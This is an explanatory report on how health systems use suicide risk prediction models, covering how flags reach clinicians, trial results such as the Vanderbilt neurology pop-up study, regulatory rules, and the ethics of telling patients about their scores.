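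Suppose 100 people in a population will have the outcome. Model A places 30 of them in the top 1% of scores and 50 in the top 10%. Model B places 20 in the top 1% and 60 in the top 10%. The two models could have the same AUC, but A is better for a costly response given only to the top 1%, and B is better for a cheap one given to the top 10%.

Houtsma, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service*, used data on 800,579 Army veterans to compare models built specifically to predict firearm suicide with a general suicide model. They tested how well each predicted firearm suicides up to ten years after discharge. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.710 for the firearm-specific approach and 0.708 for the general one, but the general model was better at the highest threshold and the firearm-specific approach was better at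 lower ones.

Lower thresholds suit low-harm responses such as counselling on safety at home. A programme offering that counselling widely might prefer the firearm-specific model, while one offering intensive care to a small number of veterans might prefer the general model. Houtsma and colleagues also compared fairness by sex and by race and ethnicity, and the firearm-specific model was the fairest at every threshold. At the highest threshold, a programme would therefore have to choose between the general model, which predicts better, and the firearm-specific model, which treats groups more evenly.

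## Presenting the prediction to a clinician

A model's flag has no effect until someone reads it and decides what to do. In REACH VET, a coordinator reads the flag first and passes the patient's name to a suitable clinician. Other health systems send the flag directly to the clinician who is about to see the patient. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* describes a pilot at Kaiser Permanente Washington, in which an indicator in the electronic record marked patients in the top 5% of predicted risk with an upcoming appointment at one mental health clinic. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee showed flags outside mental health care, to clinicians in neurology clinics at the start of the visit.

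The person who gets the flag may know the patient well, know a lot about suicide, or be in the room with the patient, but all three are seldom true of the same person. A coordinator has time to find the right clinician, but the patient is at home and has to be reached by phone. A psychiatrist can prepare before an appointment, but that route misses patients who have no appointment. A neurologist can ask the patient about suicidal thoughts straight away, but may have little practice in asking and nowhere to refer a patient who says yes.

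### A pop-up or an icon

The Vanderbilt project led to a randomized trial in neurology clinics. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first of its kind that they know of. They chose neurology because people with some neurological diseases, such as Huntington disease, have a higher risk of suicide, and because the clinics did not screen everyone for that risk.

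When a patient checked in, the model used diagnoses, prescriptions, past visits and demographic details to calculate the probability that the patient would attempt suicide within 30 days. Between August 2022 and February 2023, the calculated risk was 2% or more in 596 (8%) of 7,732 visits. For those visits, the computer randomly chose one of two displays for the clinician.

In 289 visits, a window popped up over the patient's record. The clinician could choose the Columbia screening questions, choose another kind of assessment, or dismiss the window. Dismissing it left a small notice, "elevated suicide risk score", in the patient summary panel. In the other 307 visits, the clinician saw only the notice and had to hover over it to see the same window.

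| | Pop-up and notice | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up got clinicians to act more often than the notice did. Walsh and colleagues call the difference "18-fold" in their discussion, but 18 is the odds ratio, and the rate was about 11 times as high. They had expected rates of 20% for the pop-up and 5% for the notice. The notice did about as well as they expected, and the pop-up did better.

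What the clinicians did after clicking is less clear. Only 52% of those who chose to assess the patient after a pop-up recorded an assessment, compared with 11 of the 12 who had gone looking for the notice. Some presumably assessed the patient without recording it. Others may have chosen that option just to close the window.

In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians had documented an assessment in 64 of 832 visits (8%) by patients with similar predicted risk. By that comparison, the pop-up nearly tripled the rate and the notice halved it. A small notice should not make clinicians ask less, so the most likely explanation is that the assessments were counted differently. The trial's 63 and 11 assessments all came from visits in which the clinician had first clicked to assess the patient, whereas the earlier figure comes from a search of all the notes. If the earlier rate also applied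 to the trial's 463 other visits, about 36 of them would have had a documented assessment too. In that case, the notice made little difference, and the assessment rate with the pop-up was somewhat higher than 22%.

### Nineteen expected attempts and none recorded

The flagged patients had an average predicted risk of about 3.4%. If that were accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. There were no documented attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions.

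Chance can't explain why no attempts were seen when 19 were expected, because the probability of that is less than one in 100 million. Prevention can't explain it either, because about half of the expected attempts were in the group that got only the notice, where clinicians chose to assess 4% of patients.

The model probably overstated the risk. Before the trial, the same team ran it in Vanderbilt's hospital, emergency department and surgical clinics without showing anyone the scores. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* reports that, in settings without universal screening, a suicide attempt followed 29 of the 6,517 visits with a predicted risk of 2% or more. That is 0.45%, so the model overstated the average risk for these visits more than fourfold. The team had fitted the model to a sample in which attempts were far more common than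 in real life. Partway through the study, the team improved the calibration by adjusting the scores to the first five months of outcomes, but the scores in the neurology clinics still seem to have been much too high.

At 0.45%, the trial would have had two or three attempts on average, and the chance of none is about one in twelve. Neurology outpatients may well have a lower risk than people in hospital, which would make zero attempts even less surprising.

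The absence of recorded suicidal thoughts is harder to explain. In the silent test, a record of suicidal thoughts followed 4.3% of the visits with scores above 3.2%. Even at half that rate, about a dozen of the trial's patients should have had such a record. Either these patients were at much lower risk than the hospital patients in the silent test, or the records missed some suicidal thoughts, which can easily happen when someone sees a neurologist at one hospital and goes to another in a crisis. Both explanations are plausible, but the first would mean that the alert was picking out the wrong people.

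The pop-up may still be worthwhile. If one visit in 225 is followed by a suicide attempt and asking the questions takes a minute, as the validation study assumed, clinicians spend less than four hours asking for each future attempt among the people they ask. But a score of "2%" from this model did not mean a two-in-a-hundred chance, and a neurologist who read it that way could have reacted far too strongly. The trial was also too small to show whether asking prevents attempts. Another trial now under way, listed by the trial-tracking site Syfrah, randomly assigns 4,000 emergency patients to one of two groups, and clinicians receive the risk score for only one of them.

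### How well clinicians predict on their own

Asking a clinician to check a flag makes sense only if the clinician's judgment adds something. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarizes the largest recent test of this, in which 2,577 clinicians assessed 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. After a structured interview, each clinician rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers then looked for emergency visits for a suicide attempt over the next 90 days. They also fitted a model to the 87 items that the clinicians had recorded in the interviews.

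| Setting | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of the clinician's rating | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so clinicians did reasonably well with outpatients and poorly in the emergency department, where the decision to send someone home is most urgent. The model used only information the clinicians had written down themselves, but it weighed that information better.

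This comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians. A doctor who rates a patient as high-risk may admit them, and if the admission prevents an attempt, the rating counts as a mistake. The model is fitted to outcomes after usual care, so it partly accounts for this. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022) has the same problem. Nock, Millner and colleagues asked emergency clinicians how likely each of 1,818 psychiatric patients was to attempt suicide *if untreated*, but most of the patients they then observed had been treated.

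In that study, clinicians predicted suicide attempts within a month with an AUC of 0.67. A model using health records reached 0.71, and a questionnaire that patients filled in on a tablet reached 0.76. Adding the clinicians' views to the records raised the AUC to 0.75, but adding them to the records and questionnaire combined raised it only from 0.77 to 0.78. These differences are small relative to the statistical uncertainty, and about four in ten patients did not complete the one-month survey. Still, the questionnaire did notably well, and Nock and colleagues suggest that people sometimes tell a computer things they would not tell a clinician.

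*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) examined 269,374 of the longer evaluations that follow a positive screen at VA, covering 153,736 patients. In these evaluations, clinicians rate both acute (immediate) and chronic (long-term) risk. Patients rated at high acute risk died by suicide within 30 days at about three times the rate of those rated low, so the ratings were informative. But of the 385 people who died by suicide within a year, 133 had received an evaluation in which clinicians rated both risks low.

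Of 19,183 evaluations in which a clinician rated acute risk as high, 24 were followed by a death by suicide within 30 days, or about one in 800. REACH VET's figure is one in 1,850. The two groups aren't comparable, since VA gives these evaluations mostly to people who already seem to be at risk. But if the outcome being predicted is death, a clinician's "high risk" rating is also nearly always a false positive, so an objection to a model on this ground applies to the clinician's rating too.

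Saulnier and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for everything else, none of the 14 "protective factors" on the form, which include hope for the future and social support, was associated with a lower rate of suicide. The clinicians' acute ratings did not predict suicide within 30 days either, once the model included the answers on which clinicians had presumably based them. This suggests that the ratings add little to the answers. A clinician who overrules a flag because the patient has a supportive family is relying on a factor that did not predict survival in this study, although the more intensive care given to high-risk patients may have obscured a relationship.

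### In series or in parallel

A health system can combine a model and a clinician in two basic ways. In series, the clinician assesses only the people the model flags and can overrule the model. In parallel, both assess everyone, and either can trigger a response.

Having a clinician review the people a model flags, with the power to cancel a flag, works well if both are imperfect measures of the same thing. The model can cheaply score a million people overnight, and the more expensive clinician then removes some of the false positives. The arrangement works badly if the two pick up different things. A model might be good at spotting people whose risk stays high for months, while a clinician notices that somebody is in danger this week. Or the model might do well with people who have a long psychiatric history and the clinician with people who have none. In these cases, a clinician's "no"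 is weak evidence against the risk the model found, and letting it cancel the flag discards good information.

Researchers can check whether clinicians are right to overrule the model by looking at the people whom the model flags and the clinicians clear. If the clinicians are right, these people should have a low rate of suicide attempts.

#### An emergency department in the Southwest

*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for such a check, with a short screening questionnaire in place of a clinician's full judgment. The study used 26,896 adult emergency visits at an Indian Health Service facility that serves one American Indian community in the southwestern United States. Staff had asked the patients the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, four questions about recent suicidal thoughts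 and past attempts, with a fifth for anyone who answers yes. The model used health records to predict a suicide attempt or death within 90 days, and one of these followed 102 of the visits.

Screening alone had a sensitivity of 17.8% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 2.2%. Flagging the 5% of visits with the highest scores instead raised sensitivity to 42.9% and PPV to 3.5%. Requiring both a flag and a positive screen gave the highest PPV, 5.0%, but a sensitivity of only 12.9%. Requiring only one of the two gave a sensitivity of 47.8% and a PPV of 2.7%.

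The published percentages also make it possible to work out, approximately, what happened when the two disagreed:

| Result | Visits | Attempt or death within 90 days | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag and positive screen | 250 | 13 | 5% |
| Flag, negative screen | 1,000 | 31 | 3% |
| No flag, positive screen | 570 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Neither | 25,080 | 53 | 0.2% |

A negative screen lowered a flagged patient's risk from about 5% to 3%, which was still about 15 times the rate among patients with neither a flag nor a positive screen. Cancelling the flag whenever a patient screened negative would have been a serious mistake in this emergency department, because staff would have dismissed 31 of the model's 44 correct flags.

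The table gives the model too much credit because the model's inputs included earlier screening results and recorded suicidal thoughts, so part of its success came from questions staff had already asked. The sample is also small, with the 102 visits coming from only 55 patients, and nobody has validated the questionnaire in American Indian or Alaska Native populations. The questionnaire's low sensitivity may reflect how staff asked the questions, or how much patients trusted the staff, rather than the questions themselves.

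Goklish and colleagues conclude that the series design is often unworkable, because many emergency departments already screen everyone and it would be hard to justify no longer asking some patients because a model rated them low risk. They propose keeping the screening and using the model as a safety net for patients who screen negative or were never asked. Patients who were never asked made up 37% of visits in that period. Flagging the top 5% would have given staff about 2.5 patients a day to follow up instead of one. Flagging the top 25% would raise sensitivity to about 80%, but staff would have around nine patients a day to follow up.

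#### Where the questions did better than the model

At Vanderbilt, patients' answers to screening questions predicted suicide attempts within 30 days better than a machine learning model did. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) used 120,398 visits at which a nurse had asked the Columbia questions and the model had produced a score that clinicians didn't see. The answers had an AUC of 0.82 and the model 0.73. Combining them raised the AUC to between 0.88 and 0.89.

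The answers predicted attempts within 7 days much better than the records did (0.84 against 0.73), but the two were almost level for attempts within 180 days (0.77 and 0.76). This supports the idea that the questions detect a crisis and the records detect a lasting vulnerability. The two also found different people. Of the 514 attempts within 180 days, 73 were among patients whom the model put in its top tenth for risk but the questions did not. These patients were more often men, and a quarter of them had no earlier record of suicidal thoughts or attempts, compared with 7% of those whom only the questions found.

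But combining the two helped mostly at lower thresholds, which suit a mild response such as another conversation. Among the top 5% of visits by risk, the best combination identified 75.6% of attempts and the questions alone identified 73.2%, with almost the same PPV.

One of the combinations that Wilimitis and colleagues tried is simple enough to use as a rule. If a patient discloses suicidal thoughts or behaviour, the clinician relies on the patient's answers, and otherwise on the model. This prevents a low score from overriding a disclosure or a denial from overriding a high score. The combination had the highest AUC for suicide attempts at every time interval.

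Children may resemble the patients in the Southwest more than the adults at Vanderbilt. Goklish and colleagues cite *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025), in which risk algorithms in an emergency department identified 51% of later attempts and screening identified 37%. A hospital can't tell in advance which pattern it will find, so it needs to test both methods on its own patients before deciding whether one may override the other.

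The series design is still useful where clinicians rarely ask patients about suicide. In Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, clinicians had documented a suicide risk assessment in only 8% of comparable visits, so using a model to choose whom to ask did not take assessments away from other patients. The VA as a whole uses a parallel design, because its annual screen and its clinicians' chart warnings don't depend on the model.

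### What to tell the clinician about the score

*Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (Brown, Benhamou and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 139 mental health clinicians, about half of whom gave complete answers. Most wanted to know which features had caused a patient to be flagged.

A clinician may reasonably ask why a model flagged a patient, but the answer can mislead because the variables in a model need not be causes of suicide risk. A clinician who sees "antidepressant" among the reasons and takes the patient off it would be mistaking evidence of a problem for the problem itself, and might make it worse. The same caution applies to psychiatric admissions and statins.

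Some models are also easier to explain than others. Goklish and colleagues tried logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and chose the regression because it was easier to interpret and performed about as well. Vanderbilt's model is a random forest, in which the effect of one item depends on the others, so a short list of reasons can only be approximate.

The most useful facts are ones the clinician can check or act on, such as a missed follow-up appointment or an attempt last year that the clinician didn't know about. The clinician also needs to know what the score predicts, over what period, and how often it is right. For Vanderbilt's hospital patients, an accurate alert could have read: "About 1 in 225 visits with scores this high were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. The score uses past diagnoses, prescriptions and visits, but nothing the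 patient has said today." This wording is less dramatic than "elevated suicide risk", and it gives the clinician a reason to ask about suicide without suggesting that an attempt is likely.

### How the handoff fails

**Alert fatigue** occurs when clinicians see so many alerts that they start dismissing them unread. Walsh and colleagues note that clinicians prefer passive notices while admitting that they may not see them. The trial can't show how long the pop-up's advantage would last, because the 71 clinicians received only 289 pop-ups in total over six months, or about four each. An emergency department that alerted staff to the quarter of visits with the highest predicted risk could produce four alerts in a morning.

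Letting clinicians dismiss an alert is better than forcing them to complete a form, which would encourage them to click whatever closes it fastest. Vanderbilt's design was a sensible compromise because the notice stayed in place for later after a clinician dismissed the window. It also had a comment box, which clinicians used in only 40 of the 596 visits. They mostly wrote whether they had screened the patient and whether the result was negative, but in four comments they called the alert inappropriate for the patient. A hospital can learn from such comments where its model is going wrong.

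The opposite failure is **undue trust**, often called automation bias. Clinicians are most tempted to defer to a model where their own predictions are weakest, but the model may be weak there too. In the silent test at Vanderbilt, the model's AUC for suicide attempts was 0.80 across the medical center but only 0.54 in its psychiatric settings, which is barely better than chance. If the same pop-up had appeared in both places, a psychiatrist could not have told from it that the model was less accurate in psychiatric settings. A nearly meaningless flag could then lead the psychiatrist to hospitalize a patient in a borderline case, the kind of decision that did harm in Allegheny County.

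Clinicians can also put too much trust in a patient's denial of suicidal thoughts. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* points out that many patients deny having them before harming themselves, and that emergency departments can be difficult places to disclose them. Treating a denial as suspicious is no better, because most people who deny suicidal thoughts will never make an attempt, and a patient who feels disbelieved has less reason to be candid next time. The clinician can accept the answer and still reschedule a missed appointment, ask again at the next visit, and make sure the patient knows whom to call.

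Fear of liability can distort how clinicians respond to an alert. An electronic record logs that the alert appeared and that somebody dismissed it, and a clinician may imagine a lawyer reading that log after a death. The clinician's safest course is then to do something visible, whether or not it helps the patient. This problem predates models. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* describes an Australian mental health service whose staff had filled in a risk checklist for more than 13 years, mainly to document, for medico-legal reasons, that they had considered suicide risk. A model using the service's records predicted suicide risk better than the checklist did.

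Walsh and colleagues consulted Vanderbilt's lawyers before their trial to avoid creating liability for clinicians. They also got permission to run it without individual consent, partly because a clinician might credibly disagree with an alert and decide not to ask about suicide, and a consent form would already have raised the subject. A hospital can protect clinicians' freedom to make that decision by writing down what a flag requires of staff. If the policy requires a conversation, a clinician who has had one and noted it has followed the policy, even if the patient later dies.

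### What US rules require

No US rule prescribes the wording of a suicide risk alert. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) influences the wording indirectly, by deciding which software to regulate as a medical device. A 2016 law removed some decision support software from the definition of a device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's latest guidance on which software the law excludes.

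Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that FDA regulates clinical decision support software as a device unless it qualifies for an exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the conditions for that exemption. The software must work with medical information and support recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when deciding about an individual patient.

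According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, so that independent review is possible. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds to this list relevant facts about the individual patient and what is known and unknown. A developer who followed this advice for a suicide model would tell clinicians most of what they need, provided that the account of validation gave a PPV for a stated outcome and period, not just an AUC.

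The 2026 guidance is also less strict about software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. But time-critical use can still bring software under FDA oversight, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. A monthly list like REACH VET's therefore seems less likely to be regulated as a device than an alert telling a doctor that a patient is in immediate danger.

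The second set of rules covers health records software that the federal government certifies. Developers who supply a predictive tool as part of such software must provide what officials call an AI "model card". Healthcare Dive reported when the rule was finalized that the card covers how the tool should be used, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it. The information has to be available to "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital's informatics staff might see it while the neurologist looking at the pop-up does not. The duty applies to tools supplied with certified software, so it may not cover a model that a hospital builds for itself.

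This duty may not last. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet from the office that runs the certification programme, describes a proposal to remove the model card requirements entirely. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the office's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their model cards unless a final rule removes the requirement. If it is removed, a hospital that buys a suicide risk model could still require the same information in its contract, and showing clinicians the scores without that information would be unwise.

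## Telling the person about the prediction

A clinician who reads a flag has to decide how much to tell the patient about it. By then, the health system has usually decided whether to tell patients that a computer scores their records. A hospital could announce on its website that it scores everyone but never tell anyone their result, or it could phone a flagged patient who has never heard of the program. If someone does tell the patient, the wording also matters, because "we'd like to check that you have the support you need" and "you are at high risk of suicide" can both describe the same score.

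### What VA tells veterans

Accounts differ on what clinicians tell veterans in the REACH VET call. GAO reports that VA's guidance requires clinicians to notify veterans of their increased statistical risk. VA's 2018 overview says clinicians should explain the programme and say that the veteran may benefit from enhanced care, which they could do without mentioning risk. In 2025 Matthew Miller, VA's executive director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that the calls have no script. He said a caller would describe the veteran as "at elevated risk for suicide at the present time", offer resources, and ask what the veteran thinks they could do together.

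Asking for the veteran's views is a good idea, but the score doesn't justify the phrase "at the present time". The program uses up to two years of records, and its score doesn't show whether the veteran is having a bad week. "Your records suggest a higher risk than most people's" would be more accurate.

Clinicians can use a sample script and a training video. The script describes REACH VET as identifying people at risk of hospitalization and of death from illness or suicide. This is gentler than Miller's version and also accurate. According to VA's overview, the top 0.1% spent 66 times as many days in psychiatric hospital beds as VA patients in general, and died of accidents and other external causes at 8.8 times the rate. But VA built the model to predict suicide, so a clinician who leaves out the word may spare a veteran a shock on the phone but lose their trust if they look up the programme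 and find out.

It is unclear how often clinicians say any of this. Early in the programme, the model flagged 313 veterans at one large VA facility. Staff contacted 207 of them and recorded telling only 22 that the model had identified them as high-risk, which is 7% of those flagged and 11% of those contacted. Some clinicians may have told the veteran without writing it down. Others may have thought that telling the veteran would do harm, or not known how to explain a statistical risk. These figures are old and come from one facility, but VA's national outreach figures don't cover what clinicians said. Even with an outreach rate of 99%, most flagged veterans may never learn about the flag.

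None of the steps GAO describes includes telling veterans that they have dropped off the list. Someone told in a March call that they are at elevated risk could reasonably still believe it in December.

*Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* describes pilots at two civilian health systems, Kaiser Permanente Washington and HealthPartners (in Minnesota and Wisconsin). Clinicians at both deliberately did not mention the model to patients and treated the flag as one more reason to ask questions they already asked. At HealthPartners, case managers phoned people in the top 2.5% of predicted risk and asked the Columbia screening questions.

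### What patients and clinicians want

For the same study, researchers interviewed 62 patients in 2020, 20 from each pilot and 22 from a third health system that was considering a model. When they heard about the idea, 42 reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were opposed. Some had assumed that health systems already used records this way. One ambivalent patient, who had tried to buy life insurance, feared that companies would use the predictions to deny people service.

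Fifty of the 62 people found outreach acceptable. They strongly preferred to hear from a therapist or counsellor who already knew them, and they cared most that the person had training in talking about suicide. Only a minority were comfortable with a primary care doctor raising it, and then only if they knew the doctor well. Some wanted to talk face to face, while others preferred an email because it would give them time to think. REACH VET gives the task to the veteran's own mental health clinician, which fits these preferences, but veterans who aren't in mental health treatment may hear from someone they have never met.

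Thirteen interviewees worried, without being asked, that contacting patients could cause anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen, including one of those who raised the first worry, feared that a flag would lead to coercive treatment or legal trouble, and some of them had already been through a police welfare check or an involuntary hospital stay. In total, two in five interviewees raised at least one of these fears, which is a lot for a group that mostly approved of the idea.

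The pilots can't show whether the fears are justified. Patients mostly spoke well of the conversations, and none reported that their mental health had worsened, but they usually didn't know that a model had flagged them. At least 14 of the 20 HealthPartners patients also already knew the case manager who called. We can learn from their experience how patients respond when a familiar person asks them about suicide, but very little about how they respond to being told of a prediction.

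In *A stakeholder-informed ethical framework to guide implementation of suicide risk prediction models*, Yarborough and Stumbo surveyed a larger group of people, who were less likely to have been flagged. They received 1,357 responses and also held four focus groups with 23 participants in total. Members of the health system supported this use of their data in principle, but they wanted only trusted clinicians to see the results and worried about stigma and strain in their relationship with the clinician.

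Staff are about as favourable towards these models as patients are. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* reports interviews with 40 administrators and clinicians. Of these, 60% had a good first impression of the model, and 73% thought health systems had a responsibility to monitor suicide risk using records and insurance claims. The clinicians Bentley (2022) consulted were also open to such models but wanted hospitals to consider who would have access to the predictions.

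#### Young people and their parents

For clinicians who treat young people, telling the patient may also mean telling a parent. Dayal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers*, surveyed 45 clinicians, and 18 said they would discuss a patient's risk status at an upcoming visit. One clinician described patients with disabilities whose relatives help them bathe and dress, and who may not want those relatives to know about their suicide risk as well. The team also interviewed nine young patients and one caregiver, who thought explicit consent was essential. One interviewee said that if a doctor spent an appointment for a twisted ankle asking about depression, it would feel as if the doctor wasn't listening.

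These interviews are a weak guide to how a 13-year-old would react, because the young patients' average age was almost 23. The team also excluded people who had reported being suicidal during an earlier study, so it did not interview some of the people a model would be most likely to flag.

### The case for telling

The argument from respect is that a prediction about someone's death concerns that person more than anyone else, and that staff who act on it without telling the patient are managing them instead of treating them. A trial could show that telling people has harmful effects, but no trial could settle whether this argument is right.

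Telling patients also has practical value, because they can correct a record only if they know someone is relying on it. Interviewees at the three health systems quickly named things a record may lack, such as family history, drinking and access to firearms. The clinician also has to say which entries contributed to the flag. Some entries will be useless to the patient. VA's original model, for example, gave weight to being a widower, which a veteran can neither dispute nor change. A missed appointment or an outdated diagnosis is much more useful to discuss.

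Planning together is also easier when the clinician and patient both know why they are talking. *Suicide risk communication and intervention preferences for veterans and service members* cites a finding that over 89% of first disclosures of suicidal thoughts went to relatives, friends and partners, and about 10% to professionals and crisis lines. A veteran who knows about the flag can decide whether to bring one of those people into the plan.

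A clinician who doesn't mention the prediction can also seem to disbelieve the patient. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at three health systems in which clinicians are expected to ask a flagged patient the Columbia questions even if the patient has just denied suicidal thoughts on the depression questionnaire. A patient who answers "no" and then gets a longer set of questions on the same subject may conclude that the clinician thinks they are lying. One sentence about the model would give the patient a better explanation for the extra questions.

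Finally, patients may find the flag before anyone tells them about it. VA's coordinators note the flag in the chart before the clinician calls, so a veteran could read about it days before the call if notes appear online quickly. None of these studies examined what happens then, but the risk is easy to reduce by phoning the patient before writing the note.

### The case for silence or delay

The most serious objection is that the news could make a person more hopeless. The closest test is a VA survey of 102 veterans on a psychiatric ward, who read three versions of a call introducing REACH VET. The first was VA's sample script. In the second, the caller stressed that the results usually don't apply to the people the program picks out. In the third, the caller named the risk factors in the veteran's record and asked for the veteran's ideas.

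Most veterans rated all three versions of the call as caring and helpful. When asked to imagine getting the version they liked best, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless afterwards, and 7 of the 90 who answered (8%) agreed. That is reassuring, but the same share of the 98,814 veterans whom REACH VET flagged in its first 53 months would be about 7,700 people. The true share could be higher, because a real caller doesn't know which version a veteran would like best, or lower, because imagining a call while on a psychiatric ward may be worse than getting one from a clinician you trust. Only about half of the veterans who received a questionnaire returned it.

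People often cite evidence that asking about suicide doesn't cause it. This evidence supports raising the subject with flagged patients, but it doesn't settle whether to tell them about the flag. The interview study with 62 patients relies on a 2014 review of the published literature, which found that acknowledging and talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts rather than increase them. Telling patients about the flag differs from asking because it gives them a computer's conclusion instead of letting them answer for themselves. A person who was feeling better might take that conclusion as proof that they aren't.

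Patients seem less likely to feel watched than one might expect. In the VA survey, 65% agreed that they would feel their privacy was respected, 26% were neutral and 9% disagreed. But the survey excluded patients with psychosis or mania, and someone who already believes the government is monitoring them may be badly frightened to hear that a government computer has flagged them. A clinician has good reason to wait before telling such a patient.

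Patients may also misunderstand the risk. Veterans in the survey said they understood the version with the most statistical caveats less well than the one that named their risk factors and invited their ideas. Some still preferred the version with the most caveats because it seemed less alarming. The researchers asked veterans how well they had understood but didn't test their understanding, so the survey doesn't show how high they thought the risk was after seeing any of the three versions.

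Among the fears about telling patients about a prediction, the fear that they will conceal suicidal thoughts has the strongest indirect support. Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018) reports on research suggesting that some patients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear what will happen if they disclose them. Patients who learn that a computer is analyzing their answers have another reason to be guarded, but so do patients who discover that they were scored in secret, and they also have a grievance. The risk of concealment therefore counts against both telling patients and keeping the scoring secret. None of the studies here compared patients who were told about a flag with similar patients who were not, which is the comparison a health system would need.

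Telling people about the prediction seems the better default until somebody makes the case against it, with exceptions that a clinician can explain. A short delay is often sensible. If a psychiatrist is due to see the patient on Thursday and has no reason to think the matter is urgent, it is better to have the conversation then than by phone on Monday.

### Consent, opting out and reading the record

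US privacy law (HIPAA) generally lets a health system use patients' records for treatment and for running its services without their consent, which usually covers scoring their suicide risk. Research normally requires consent, but an ethics board can waive it. In the trial that Stumbo and colleagues describe, the board waived it partly because the team expected about 395,000 patients. The trial includes every patient at more than 50 clinics.

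The young patients and the caregiver interviewed by Dayal and colleagues wanted more than this, and some clinicians in the same study suggested letting patients opt in or out and choose who sees their data. A patient who opts out might not want the program to score them, might accept the score but not want phone calls, or might want the clinician to use the prediction without mentioning it. A single box on a form would not distinguish between these preferences. Asking for consent beforehand would respect people more fully, but many would never get round to answering, and they might include the isolated people it is most important to reach.

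Allowing people to refuse may be less risky than health systems fear. In Simon's outreach trial, the patients who declined the invitation had the lowest rate of self-harm. This is only weak evidence, because they were declining a service, not the scoring of their records. A reasonable minimum would be a plain public notice that the health system scores records, an easy way to refuse calls, and a question at a routine visit about whom the patient would want to hear from if staff became concerned.

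HIPAA also gives patients a right to see most of their records, apart from a therapist's separate session notes. The right covers records that staff use to make decisions about a patient, which seems to include a score that determines whom they call. A clinician can refuse access if it is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but a general worry that the patient will be upset isn't enough. A policy of not telling patients about their scores therefore can't guarantee that they won't find out.

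Other staff can read the record too. *Managing Risk and Care* (2025) explains that a warning in a VA patient's record appears whenever anyone opens the record, so VA may place one only if staff need the information from the first moment of contact and the risk outweighs the loss of privacy. That rule applies to clinicians' warnings. A model's flag is weaker evidence of danger, so it should be no more conspicuous than a clinician's warning. A patient who is told about the flag should also be told who can see it.

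Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions for health data generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the exception is based on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

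A programme like REACH VET would probably fall outside the rule, because a clinician reads the chart and decides what to offer, and a phone call is unlikely to count as a significant effect. Software that automatically sent the police would be much more likely to fall under it. The clinician's review has to be real. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. A hospital whose staff approved every flag without reading the chart would therefore find it hard to argue that the rule didn't apply.

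### Turning "30 times the average" into plain numbers

The 30-fold figure that McCarthy and colleagues quote for the top 0.1% is easy to misread. Someone who hears only "30 times" may think their risk is 30%, or that they are likely to die.

In the 2018 data from Harris and colleagues, 179 of about 6.28 million patients died by suicide in a typical 30-day period, or about 2.85 in 100,000. Thirty times that average is about 86 in 100,000. So if 10,000 people had this level of risk, about 9 would die by suicide in the next 30 days and 9,991 would not. The rate among flagged patients in 2018 was lower, at about 5 in 10,000.

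These numbers can mislead in the other direction, because a risk of 9 in 10,000 sounds too small to justify a call. If a veteran asks, the figure that includes attempts is probably more useful, at about 5 in every 100 flagged patients within 30 days. It explains the call without suggesting that an attempt is likely. The caller should add that the figure is for everyone on the list, and that nobody knows where any one person falls within that group.

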